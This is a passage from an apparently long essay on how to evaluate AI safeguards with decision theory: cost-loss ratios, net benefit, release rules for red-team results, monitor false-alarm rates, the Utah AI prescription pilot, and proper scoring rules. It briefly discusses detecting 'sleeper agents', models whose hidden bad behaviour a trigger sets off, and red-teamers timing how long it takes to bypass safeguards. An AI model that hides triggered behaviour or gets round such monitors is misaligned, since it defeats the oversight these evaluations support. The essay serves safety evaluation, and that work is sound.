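40/1,000 − (90/1,000) × (1/9) = 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03

This is worth as much as finding three cancers in every 100 men without a single unnecessary biopsy. Doing no biopsies has a net benefit of zero. Doing a biopsy on all 1,000 men finds all 100 cancers but adds 900 unnecessary biopsies, so its net benefit at this threshold is also zero. The test is the best of the three policies, even though it is correct for only 85% of the men and doing no biopsies would be correct for 90%. A doctor who worries more about cancer, and has a threshold of 5%, should prefer to do a biopsy on everyone, because the net benefit at that threshold is 0.053 for universal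 biopsies and 0.035 for the test.

Net benefit is the cost-loss model in different units. The threshold t is C/L, so the odds are C/(L − C). Compared with never protecting, each hit saves L − C and each false alarm wastes C. The total saving is

hits × (L − C) − false alarms × C

and dividing it by n × (L − C) gives the formula for net benefit. The idea is also older than 2006. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces it to the profit formula that Peirce wrote in response to Finley's tornado forecasts. Peirce multiplied the hits by a profit, subtracted the false alarms multiplied by a loss, and divided by the number of forecasts. Net benefit is Peirce's result divided by the profit from one hit.

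Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit ranks tests in the same order as decision loss at any single cost ratio. At a C/L of 0.02, Monitor A, which caught 90 of 100 harmful responses with 100 false alarms, has a net benefit of 0.0088. Monitor B, which caught 60 with 20 false alarms, has a net benefit of 0.0060.

One objection is that the evaluator may not know the threshold. Vickers and colleagues reply that a doctor without one cannot use the test. If a model gives a patient a 40% risk and nobody can say whether 40% is high or low, the number doesn't help anyone decide. This seems right for the doctor, but less so for an evaluator whose results will go to many users with different thresholds.

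Vickers and colleagues also reject the emphasis on statistical precision that motivates many average-error metrics. They imagine someone rushing home who has records of two bus routes, one averaging 30 minutes and the other 35. That person should take the faster route even if the difference is not statistically significant, because they have to choose one and the evidence favours the first. The argument is sound when the choice can't wait. But a developer can often postpone a release and run more tests, and then the size of the standard error matters a great deal. Vickers and colleagues do accept that confidence intervals can help people decide whether to do more research.

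### From a test result to a release decision

Researchers running a diagnostic study can count hits and false alarms because they eventually learn who had cancer. Someone deciding whether to release an AI system has one system and a test result, so she needs a rule for turning that result into a decision. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives such a rule for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company, but describes the mathematics as elementary, and readers can check it by hand.

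The rule compares two hypotheses, that the system is unsafe and that its risk is acceptable. It needs three quantities:

- The prior odds O₀ are the probability that the system is unsafe divided by the probability that it is acceptable, as judged before the test.
- The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of the test result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. A value below 1 is evidence of safety.
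- The loss ratio is the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of a needless delay. Kaur writes it as L, so here L is a ratio of two costs and not the loss in the cost-loss table.

Releasing the system has the lower expected cost when

P(unsafe | result) × cost of unsafe release ≤ P(acceptable | result) × cost of needless delay

Dividing both sides by P(acceptable | result) and by the cost of unsafe release leaves the odds after the test on the left and 1/L on the right. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the test are O₀ × Λ. The developer should therefore release only if

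Λ ≤ 1/(L × O₀)

Suppose a regulator thinks an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and that the system is as likely to be unsafe as not. Then L is 100, O₀ is 1, and Λ must be at most 0.01, so an acceptable system must be at least 100 times as likely as an unsafe one to produce the result. After such a result, the probability that the system is unsafe is at most 1 in 101. This is the cost-loss rule expressed in odds.

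For a test with no failures, Λ is easy to calculate. Suppose an unsafe system fails on 1% of requests and an acceptable one on 0.5%. The chance of passing a single request is 0.99 for the first and 0.995 for the second, so 520 independent requests without a failure give

Λ = (0.99/0.995)^520 = 0.073

That is fairly strong evidence of safety, but not enough for this regulator, who would need 915 clean requests at these rates and far more at lower rates. A regulator who began with odds of 1 to 9 that the system was unsafe would need Λ to fall only to 0.09, so the 520 requests would be enough. One who began with odds of 9 to 1 would need it to fall to 0.0011. Two people who agree about the test and the costs can therefore disagree about the release because they started with different opinions of the system.

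The verdict also depends on which failure rates count as unsafe and acceptable. The hypothetical model complied with three of 1,000 criminal requests. If unsafe means a failure rate of 1% and acceptable means 0.5%, each failure multiplies Λ by 2 and each refusal multiplies it by 0.99/0.995, for a total of 0.053. Three failures are then evidence of safety, because an unsafe model would probably have had more. If unsafe means 0.4% and acceptable means 0.2%, Λ is 1.08 and the same result is almost no evidence either way. Real failure rates are not confined to two values, so the choice of these rates can matter as much as the costs.

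Still, the rule shows that the decision depends on how likely a test result is for an unsafe system relative to an acceptable one, not on the attack success rate alone, which is what testers usually report. Suppose a team of attackers breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a new system, Λ is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If the team instead broke 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, Λ would be 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, and its failure would be much weaker evidence of safety. Kaur recommends trying each attack method on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and also estimating how often the method succeeds against acceptable models.

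Kaur's argument is weaker on rare harms. Kaur keeps the loss ratio L at 100 while the unsafe system's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and then to 0.01%, and concludes that a regulator needs about ten times as many clean requests at each step. But L normally depends on the failure rate. Suppose an unsafe system will handle a million requests, each failure does $1,000 of harm, and a needless delay costs $100,000. At a failure rate of 1%, releasing the system does $10 million of harm, so L is 100. At 0.01%, the harm is $100,000, so L is 1. With even prior odds, the rule would then allow release without any test.

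For L to stay at 100, each failure would have to do 100 times as much harm or the system would have to handle 100 times as many requests. Some dangers may well meet one of these conditions. A single answer that helps someone make a biological weapon could do far more damage than an insult, and rare failures matter in practice when a system has many millions of users. But the developer has to estimate severity and exposure for each kind of harm. Rarity alone is a reason for less protection, even though it makes the harm harder to test for.

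### Detectors and false-alarm rates

Costs also matter when developers choose a detector to flag individual responses. The operator flags each response whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate (the share of harmful responses flagged) but also the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless responses flagged). The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the AUC-ROC (or AUC) described earlier.

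Two detectors can have the same AUC but make different errors. Suppose hypothetical detector X scores 90% of harmful responses above every harmless one, but does no better than chance on the other 10%. Hypothetical detector Y gives harmful responses the same distribution of scores as the top-scoring 10% of harmless ones. Both have an AUC of 0.95.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate of X | Detection rate of Y |
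|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 100% |

Suppose the operator handles a million responses, of which 100 are harmful. A human review costs $1 and prevents a loss of $1,000 if the response is harmful. With X at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, reviewers check about 1,090 responses and prevent $90,000 of harm. With Y at the same rate, they check about 1,001 responses and prevent $1,000. At these costs, Y is not worth using at any threshold.

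Examples like this motivated *PSA: Consider alternatives to AUROC when reporting classifier metrics for alignment*, an appeal to AI safety researchers from someone who had worked on data privacy. Privacy researchers had noticed that an attack could confidently reveal a secret about one person in 1,000 while doing no better than chance on everyone else. Such an attack is a serious breach, but it can have the same AUC as one that does slightly better than chance on everyone and cannot confidently reveal anyone's secret. Privacy researchers therefore began reporting detection rates at fixed, very low false-alarm rates.

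The appeal asked safety researchers to report detection rates at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot ROC curves on logarithmic scales, which spread out the region where false alarms are rare. It was a response to an Anthropic post about detecting "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour that a trigger can set off. Most of the detectors in that post had an AUC of about 99%, so AUC could hardly separate them. Readers could estimate detection rates at 1% false alarms from the post's graphs, but not at 0.1%. The researchers behind the post liked the suggestion and replied with a new plot and a table of detection rates at the three false-alarm rates.

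The three rates are a useful default for operators who can tolerate few false alarms, but they don't replace knowing the costs. If a missed harmful response costs $100,000 instead of $1,000, the operator can afford to review 10% of all traffic. Y then catches every harmful response for about $100,000 in reviews, while X still misses nine, at a loss of $900,000. Y is now much better than X, although it does worse at all three recommended rates. Low rates are also hard to measure, because in a test with 1,000 harmless responses, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is a single response.

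ROC curves also don't show whether a detector's scores are accurate as probabilities. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a prostate cancer model's predictions by ten would not change its AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order. But a man with a 40% risk would be told 4%, and would probably refuse a biopsy he needed. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes an actual comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one with the better AUC, 0.67 against 0.61, was somewhat miscalibrated, so doctors could not use AUC to choose between them. Detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates have the same limitation, since they too depend only on the order of the scores. Net benefit does reflect miscalibration, because it counts the results of acting on the stated probabilities.

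### Thresholds for safeguards

Detectors are one of several safeguards that a developer may use to prevent misuse, along with others such as training a model to refuse and banning abusive accounts. Before releasing a system, the developer needs to know whether the safeguards as a whole are good enough. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, worked with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT on which metrics should measure this and what thresholds on those metrics would correspond to a given level of risk. Their paper, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents their answer as an example safety case, a structured argument, supported by several kinds of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

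In the hypothetical example, a developer hires red-teamers to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort a malicious user would need to get past them. Testing all the safeguards together is often impractical, so the developer can test them separately and combine the results. The developer then enters the estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much requiring that effort would reduce real misuse. The model also uses tests of what the system can do and assumptions about who might misuse it and how. The developer compares the resulting risk estimate with a limit set in advance.

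Suppose, to use invented numbers, that misuse would do $50 million of harm a year without safeguards and the developer will accept $5 million. The safeguards must then prevent 90% of the harm. If, according to the uplift model, they will prevent that much when bypassing them takes 40 hours of work, the release threshold is 40 hours. If red-teamers bypass them in 25 hours, the system isn't ready for release.

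This is better than reporting 25 hours and leaving the reader to guess whether that is a lot. The weakest step is inferring harm from effort. A developer can time red-teamers, but it is much harder to find out how many criminals would give up after 25 hours, and if nearly all of them would, the same safeguards should pass. The limit of $5 million also needs a justification. In the cost-loss model, the right limit depends on what the next safeguard costs and how well it works. People disagree over who should set such limits, but somebody has to set them before anyone can use the red-team result to make a decision.

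In the example, the developer keeps estimating the risk after release, because new ways around the safeguards will appear and more people will try them. It does this through repeated evaluations or by paying outsiders who report a successful attack. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment. The institute presents this as one possible approach. A developer could instead argue that a system is not capable enough to do serious harm even without safeguards.

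### More than two actions

It is fair to object to the cost-loss model that real decisions are rarely yes or no, and that a developer can revise them later. The model can handle several options with a larger table. The table below gives the total costs, in millions of dollars, for the earlier choice between full release, restrictions that prevent 80% of a $1 billion harm, and a delay.

| | Full release would cause the harm | Full release would not cause the harm |
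|---|---|---|
| Release | 1,000 | 0 |
| Restrict | 205 | 5 |
| Hold | 20 | 20 |

Each step towards more protection has its own cost-loss ratio, which is the extra cost divided by the extra harm prevented. The ratio is 5/800 for restriction and 15/200 for going from restriction to holding, which gives the same limits as before, 0.6% and 7.5%. An evaluator can therefore treat a choice among three actions as two yes-or-no decisions and score a test at both ratios. The evaluator can also use the ratios to find options that are never worth taking. If the restrictions prevented only 10% of the harm, the ratios would be 5% and 1.7%, and at every probability either release or holding would cost no more than restriction.

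A third option, restricted release, can also make weak evidence useful. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean requests lower the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 6.8%. If "unsafe" means the system would cause this harm, 6.8% is too high for full release but low enough for restricted release.

Companies are beginning to build such choices into their procedures. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes a gate for business uses of AI with three outcomes: reject, conditional and scale. The company sets the thresholds before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a favoured system. In a pilot at a global bank, the best model for drafting credit memos made unsupported statements in 1.6% of its sentences, against a limit of 5%. *EnterpriseVal* also requires testing the human reviewers by planting errors in the system's output and counting how many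 they catch. The cost-loss calculation needs this figure because review is often the restriction, and the share of errors that reviewers catch limits how much harm it can prevent.

Utah has put a graduated decision of this kind into practice. In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues initial prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system serves only adults, offers only topical treatments, excludes severe acne and must choose from preapproved options. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company's own description, physician review loosens in three stages:

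| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives a different schedule for the later reviews, daily in the second stage and weekly in the third. To move to the next stage, the company must obtain written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

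The two targets serve different purposes. Agreement measures average error, so it counts a dispute over two similar creams the same as a dangerous mistake. It is reasonably informative even with 100 patients. If each receives one prescription, a system with a true agreement rate of 90% would reach the 95% target only about 6% of the time. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier use.

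The other target concerns severe harm, which is hard to measure in a small sample. Suppose a review costs $10. An ineffective cream might cost a patient $50 in money and inconvenience, which gives a cost-loss ratio of 0.2, so an error rate of 4% would not justify reviewing every prescription. A serious reaction might cost $20,000, which gives a ratio of 0.0005. If physicians could prevent such reactions, they should keep reviewing every prescription unless the risk is below one in 2,000. Observing 500 patients cannot establish that the risk is this low, because even at one in 1,000, twice the threshold, there is a 61% chance that none of them would have a serious reaction. The first stage is even less informative about severe harm from the system alone, because two physicians have approved every prescription.

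The case for loosening review therefore rests mostly on what doctors already know about acne creams, which the company describes as well understood and low risk. The limits on which patients and drugs the system can handle probably do more to prevent serious harm than the count of adverse events. Utah has used larger review groups in a pilot with more dangerous drugs. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes an AI system that renews 192 medicines for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. Greater potential harm justifies a longer period of review, although renewing a drug a patient already takes is safer in some ways than starting a new one.

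The pilot's terms also affect who pays for mistakes. A company that saves money on review but can pass the resulting losses on to patients will loosen its safeguards too soon. Utah's contract with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the system's outputs cause.

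Utah may soon write similar distinctions into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft the state published on November 24. The draft distinguishes systems that wait for a clinician's decision, systems that act first under an approved written protocol, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. Review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, only the first stage of the acne pilot has meaningful review. Later checks can stop a treatment early and reveal that the system is getting worse, but they cannot prevent the first harmful dose, so they reduce the expected loss less than advance approval does.

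## The case for scoring across a range of costs

One evaluation often informs many decisions. A company that sells a program for flagging harmful AI responses may have a bank, a school and a games studio as customers, and the same missed response can do very different damage at each. Net benefit requires a threshold, and no single threshold suits all three. Weather services have long had this problem. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) gives the example of a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. The crew of a small boat looking at the same forecast might stay in harbour at 5%.

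Sometimes the evaluator doesn't know the costs at all. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues point out in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) that users may keep their costs confidential, and that researchers often develop a forecasting method with no particular user in mind. Developers who publish a safety evaluation are usually in a similar position, since they can't know everyone who will rely on it.

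Even when an evaluator knows an operator's threshold, testing monitors only at that threshold can be too narrow. Suppose the evaluator uses only a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, at which the operator reviews any response with more than a 1% probability of harm. One monitor gives every suspicious response a 2% probability. Another gives 2% to doubtful responses and 90% to flagrant ones. The two score equally well because the operator reviews all these responses with either monitor. An operator with a ratio of 0.2 would find only the second monitor useful.

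### Proper scores as averages of decision losses

Several familiar scores already cover many ratios at once. Let p be the forecast probability that a response is harmful. As before, c stands for C/L, and the decision loss is c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss, in units of L. If the response is harmful, the users who lose are those with c at or above p, because they did not protect. If it is harmless, the losers are those with c below p, because they did. Adding up these losses over all ratios, with a weight w(c) for each ratio, gives

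score if harmful = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc

score if harmless = ∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc

Every score of this form is proper for any non-negative weights. At each cost ratio, forecasters minimize the loss they expect for the user by reporting what they believe, so honest reports also minimize the expected weighted total. Conversely, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events has this form, apart from some technical exceptions. Flores and colleagues credit Shuford, Albert and Massengill with the first version of this result in 1966, and Schervish with recognizing in 1989 that the integral runs over decisions with different cost ratios. Anyone who chooses a proper score is therefore also choosing how much weight to give each cost ratio.

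The Brier score gives all cost ratios equal weight. With w(c) = 1, the two integrals are (1 − p)²/2 and p²/2. Each is half the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so the Brier score itself needs w(c) = 2. The factor of 2 doesn't change any ranking. Flores and colleagues omit it when they state the theorem, although the proof in their appendix produces it.

Log loss, the cross-entropy penalty that engineers use in training, has the weight 1/(c(1 − c)). One factor cancels in each integral, which leaves

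∫ₚ¹ (1/c) dc = −ln p

∫₀ᵖ 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − p)

This weight is 4 at a ratio of 0.5, about 101 at 0.01 and about 1,001 at 0.001. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the same weights for the two scores and verifies the log-loss identity numerically to four decimal places.

Log loss looks like the better of the two for safety work because severe harms have low cost-loss ratios, but its weight grows without limit as the ratio approaches 0 or 1. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that log loss makes this mistake "an unforgivable sin". In the paper's comparison of solar-flare forecasts, the Korean Space Weather Agency had an infinite average log loss. The penalty has some justification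 for a safety monitor, because even the most cautious operator won't look at a response after a forecast of zero, but it means that a single response can determine the result of the whole comparison.

### Two judges

Suppose a developer tests two automated judges, which are programs that read an AI system's responses and estimate the probability that each one is harmful. The test contains 1,000 responses, of which 10 are harmful. Judge A gives eight of the harmful responses a probability of 0.9 and everything else 0.001. Judge B gives all 10 harmful responses and 20 harmless ones 0.3, and the rest 0. Their Brier scores are

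A: (8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.999² + 990 × 0.001²)/1,000 = 0.0021

B: (10 × 0.7² + 20 × 0.3²)/1,000 = 0.0067

A's score is less than a third of B's, and lower is better. A's log loss is also lower, but only slightly, at 0.0156 compared with 0.0192.

An operator with a ratio of 0.01 reviews every response with a probability of harm above 1%. With A, she reviews eight responses and misses two harmful ones, for a decision loss of 2 × 0.99L = 1.98L. With B, she reviews 30 responses and catches all 10 harmful ones. The 20 unnecessary reviews give her a decision loss of 20 × 0.01L = 0.2L, about a tenth of her loss with A.

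| Cost-loss ratio c | Errors with A | Loss with A | Errors with B | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 990 false alarms | 0.50L | 20 false alarms | 0.01L |
| 0.01 | 2 misses | 1.98L | 20 false alarms | 0.20L |
| 0.05 | 2 misses | 1.90L | 20 false alarms | 1.00L |
| 1/11 | 2 misses | 1.82L | 20 false alarms | 1.82L |
| 0.2 | 2 misses | 1.60L | 20 false alarms | 4.00L |
| 0.5 | 2 misses | 1.00L | 10 misses | 5.00L |
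| 0.95 | 10 misses | 0.50L | 10 misses | 0.50L |

The losses are equal at c = 1/11, where 20c = 2(1 − c). B is better for operators with a lower ratio, and A is better for those with a ratio between 1/11 and 0.9. Above 0.9, the two are equally good because the operator reviews nothing.

About 83% of A's lead on the Brier score comes from ratios between 0.3 and 0.9. At those ratios, a review costs 30% to 90% of the harm it might prevent, so an operator ignores all of B's warnings. Few operators who worry about serious harm face ratios that high. B's advantage below 1/11 offsets only about 4% of A's advantage above it on the Brier score, but about 70% on log loss, so A and B are much closer on log loss.

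Correcting A's probabilities would not help the operator at 0.01. A gave a probability of 0.001 to 992 responses, two of which were harmful, so the correct probability for the group is about 0.002. That is still well below 0.01, so she would be right not to review them all. A's scores do not separate the two harmful responses from the 990 harmless ones. However, B's lead at this ratio comes from only two responses, so a developer should test both judges on many more harmful examples before choosing between them.

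### Murphy diagrams and dominance

A Murphy diagram shows this comparison at every ratio. It plots average decision loss against c, with one curve per forecaster. Allan Murphy discussed several plots of this kind in 1977, and Ehm and colleagues named theirs after him. The area under each curve is half the Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues double the height of the curves, so the area is the full Brier score and the height at c = 0.5 is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are wrong.

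Users can find their ratio on the horizontal axis and choose the forecaster with the lowest curve there, without telling anyone their costs. A user who knows the ratio only roughly can see whether a more precise estimate would change their choice. Between the two judges, a user who is unsure whether c is 1% or 5% should choose B either way.

If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first dominates the second and is at least as good for every user. It also does at least as well on every proper score, since each is a weighted average of the same curve, so there is no need to argue about which score to use. In the solar-flare comparison, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts dominate the Korean agency's.

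Checking for dominance in a finite set of forecasts takes only a few calculations. The loss curves are straight lines between neighbouring stated probabilities, so we only need to compare them at each stated probability and just below it. The judges used only the probabilities 0, 0.001, 0.3 and 0.9. Neither judge dominates, because B has the lower loss at 0.001 (0.02L against about 2L) and A has the lower loss just below 0.3 (1.4L against 6L).

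A forecaster is sure to dominate another if they make ideal use of everything the other knows, but few do, and the curves of real forecasts often cross. Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for an artificial set of 10 forecasters and 21 events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 possible pairs.

Murphy diagrams have two practical limits for safety work. First, ratios below 0.05 occupy a thin strip at the left of an ordinary plot, so an evaluator interested in severe harm should stretch that part of the axis. Plotting the log-odds of c does this, and the area under the curve then equals the log loss. Second, the theorem covers only yes-or-no events. Ehm and colleagues think no comparable reduction is feasible for three or more outcomes, such as no harm, minor harm and catastrophe. An evaluator can instead draw one diagram for whether any harm will occur and another for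 whether a catastrophe will.

### Ratios that nobody has

Advocates of net benefit object to giving every ratio equal weight. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, imagine patients having cancer surgery, 20% of whom have cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, while leaving cancer in them leads to a recurrence. One test finds 50% of the affected patients and correctly clears 95% of the others. A second test finds 95% and clears 50%. Surgeons should clearly want the second. If each test result counts as a forecast of 0 or 1, however, the first has the better Brier score (0.14 against 0.41, where lower is better). Net benefit at a threshold of 5% is higher for the second test (0.169) than for the first (0.098).

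The mixture theorem explains the reversal. Among 1,000 patients, the first test produces 100 misses and 40 false alarms, and the second 10 misses and 400 false alarms. The second has the lower decision loss when

400c + 10(1 − c) < 40c + 100(1 − c)

which means c < 0.2. Surgeons in this situation have ratios in that range, but it makes up only a fifth of the range that the Brier score covers.

The same paper compares a model that underestimated risk with one that overestimated it. The first had the better Brier score, although overestimating was the safer mistake. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a small example of the same problem. If the true risk is 10%, a forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1 and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125, so the forecast of 0% scores better. Yet all users with ratios below 0.1 should protect, and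 only the forecast of 25% would lead them to do so. The overestimate harms users with ratios between 0.1 and 0.25, who would protect when they shouldn't.

Assel and colleagues argue from wrong rankings like these. Flores and colleagues read the paper as a complaint about averaging over ratios that no clinician would consider plausible, and the arithmetic supports that reading. They reply that an evaluator can keep the averaging and restrict it to a plausible range. If the range runs from a to b, the evaluator changes every forecast below a to a and every forecast above b to b, and does the same to the outcomes, so that 1 becomes b and 0 becomes a. With the factor of two restored,

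average decision loss between a and b = (Brier score of clipped forecasts − Brier score of clipped outcomes)/(2(b − a))

Each Brier score in the formula compares the clipped numbers with the real outcomes. For a range from 0.01 to 0.05, the sums of squares over the 1,000 responses are 9.279 for judge A, 9.172 for judge B and 9.124 for the clipped outcomes. These give average losses of 1.94L for A and 0.60L for B, so B's loss is less than a third of A's.

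The clipped score is proper but not strictly proper, because the honest probability is the only forecast with the best expected score when it lies within the range, but many forecasts do equally well when it lies outside. For example, A's 0.9 and B's 0.3 both count as 0.05. Clipping doesn't harm users whose ratio is in the range, but the score is not a guide for users whose ratio is outside it.

Doctors disagree about the risk threshold for giving tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer, for example, and Flores and colleagues found proposals between 1.66% and 3%. The model they built specifically for a 2% threshold had the worst Brier score of the four they compared but the best clipped score over that range.

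The result depends on the range. If the range starts at zero, judge B has the lower average loss when the upper end is below about 0.18, and judge A does when it is higher. An evaluator who picks the range after seeing the forecasts could therefore choose which judge wins. Assel and colleagues object to using the ordinary Brier score to decide which test patients should get, but they have used it themselves in the early stages of building models.

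### Choosing and learning the weights

A range with sharp cutoffs only crudely describes what users need. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes a more general family of weighted scores tied to clinical usefulness. Flores and colleagues prefer a simple interval because doctors can name the lowest and highest plausible thresholds but would struggle to describe how thresholds are distributed between them. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses adjustable weights to score AI agents' stated probabilities of completing a task, and compares an asymmetric score with the Brier score and log loss.

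An evaluator may have several rival guesses about users' thresholds, such as that most are near 1% or near 10%. Averaging the guesses may give poor protection if one of them is right. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) starts with the highest weight any guess gives each threshold, then rescales the weights and sets a minimum. This gives the best worst-case guarantee for a fixed total weight. In two synthetic experiments, the guarantee was better than with equal or averaged weights, but the trained models did not always perform better.

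The base rate may be uncertain too. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) fixes the cost ratio and averages over different base rates instead. This may suit an operator who knows what a review costs but not how many harmful requests will arrive next year.

*Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) proposes learning the weights in a proper score from the results of decisions. The method applies to forecasts of quantities. For example, a shop might forecast how many umbrellas it will sell and use the forecast to decide how many to stock, and the outcome determines its profit. A neural network adjusts the weights until the scores match the results as closely as possible. Researchers can use the learned score to compare new forecasts without running the whole decision process each time.

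These weights apply to levels of the quantity, not to cost ratios, but they serve a similar purpose. A shop that loses far more by running out of umbrellas than by having a few left over needs accuracy at some levels of demand more than at others. To make sure the score still rewards honest forecasts, Shahroudi and colleagues allow only two kinds of change. They can stretch or compress the scale of the quantity, in the same way for forecast and outcome, and they can multiply the final score by a positive number or add a constant. They prove that, within the class of transformations they consider, no others keep every proper score proper.

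A perfect match isn't always possible. The log score depends only on how likely the forecast made the value that occurred, while the continuous ranked probability score, another common measure, depends on the whole forecast. None of the permitted changes removes that difference, so the choice of starting score limits what the network can learn.

The experiments covered synthetic and real prediction tasks, none of them in AI safety. A monitor's operator might be able to use the idea, because reviewers can record which responses caused harm and how much. The idea is much less promising for release decisions, where there are few past results to learn from and the worst losses may never have occurred.

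### The decisions a forecaster expects

Some philosophers hold that accuracy is the only thing that makes a belief good as a belief. They measure accuracy with proper scoring rules, so they too have to explain which rule is the right one. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, doubts that any intuitive notion of accuracy can settle this and argues that the right rule depends on the decisions a person expects to face.

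Alice is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with the umbrella and nothing without it. She loses at least 1 in the rain either way, so the wrong choice adds 3 to her loss on a wet day and 2 on a dry day. If p is the probability she assigns to rain, she should carry the umbrella when 3p > 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 2/5. Her decision therefore depends only on whether p is above or below 2/5.

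Usually Alice doesn't know which decisions her belief about rain will have to guide. She can still judge how likely she is to face a decision with each threshold and how much would be at stake. Levinstein multiplies the two:

w(c) = probability density of facing threshold c × expected stakes at that threshold

By Schervish's theorem, these weights define a proper score. The Brier score is right for someone who expects every threshold to be equally likely and the stakes to be constant, but few people are in that position. A homeowner will pay much more for insurance if the chance of a fire is 1% than if it is 0.01%, so log loss, which weights low thresholds heavily, is roughly right in that range. But log loss also gives great weight to the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, which will hardly affect anything the homeowner does.

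The stakes can change which of the two judges is better. Suppose operators are spread evenly over all cost ratios and a review costs each of them $1. A harmful response then costs $100 for an operator with a ratio of 0.01 and $2 for one with a ratio of 0.5. The stakes are 1/c dollars, so the weight is 1/c, and the integrals give a score of p for a harmless response and p − 1 − ln p for a harmful one. The average loss per 1,000 responses is $12.85 with A and $11.04 with B, so B is the better judge over the full range, although A had the better Brier score and log loss.

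Using equal weights assumes that a missed response is equally damaging for everyone and that users differ only in what protection costs them. Flores and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. For AI monitors, the opposite is probably closer to the truth, because reviewers' wages vary much less than the damage a harmful response can do.

Levinstein also assumes that a decision does not affect the event, as carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain. This assumption is less likely to hold for AI misuse, because attackers may notice what an operator blocks and change their requests. The old probabilities then no longer apply.

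### Trusting an AI with decisions

Levinstein and other researchers have since applied similar reasoning to the larger question of when a person should let an AI system make decisions for her. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) consider how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning the options and problems open to it. They distinguish handing over every possible decision from handing over only some.

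A 2021 theorem by Dorst and colleagues gives the condition for a person to hand over every decision to a system that shares her values. She must totally trust the system, which means that for any quantity and any threshold t, if she learns that the system's expected value for the quantity is at least t, her own expected value must then be at least t too.

Herrmann and colleagues prove a second theorem for the case where values may differ. For every pair of actions, if the person would prefer one after learning exactly what the system believes and wants, the system must prefer it too. That amounts to near-perfect alignment. The condition is strict because it covers every decision, including a choice between just the two actions on which they disagree, and she would do better to make that choice herself. The theorem also requires the system to be certain of its own beliefs and values, and the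 set of possible actions to be rich enough.

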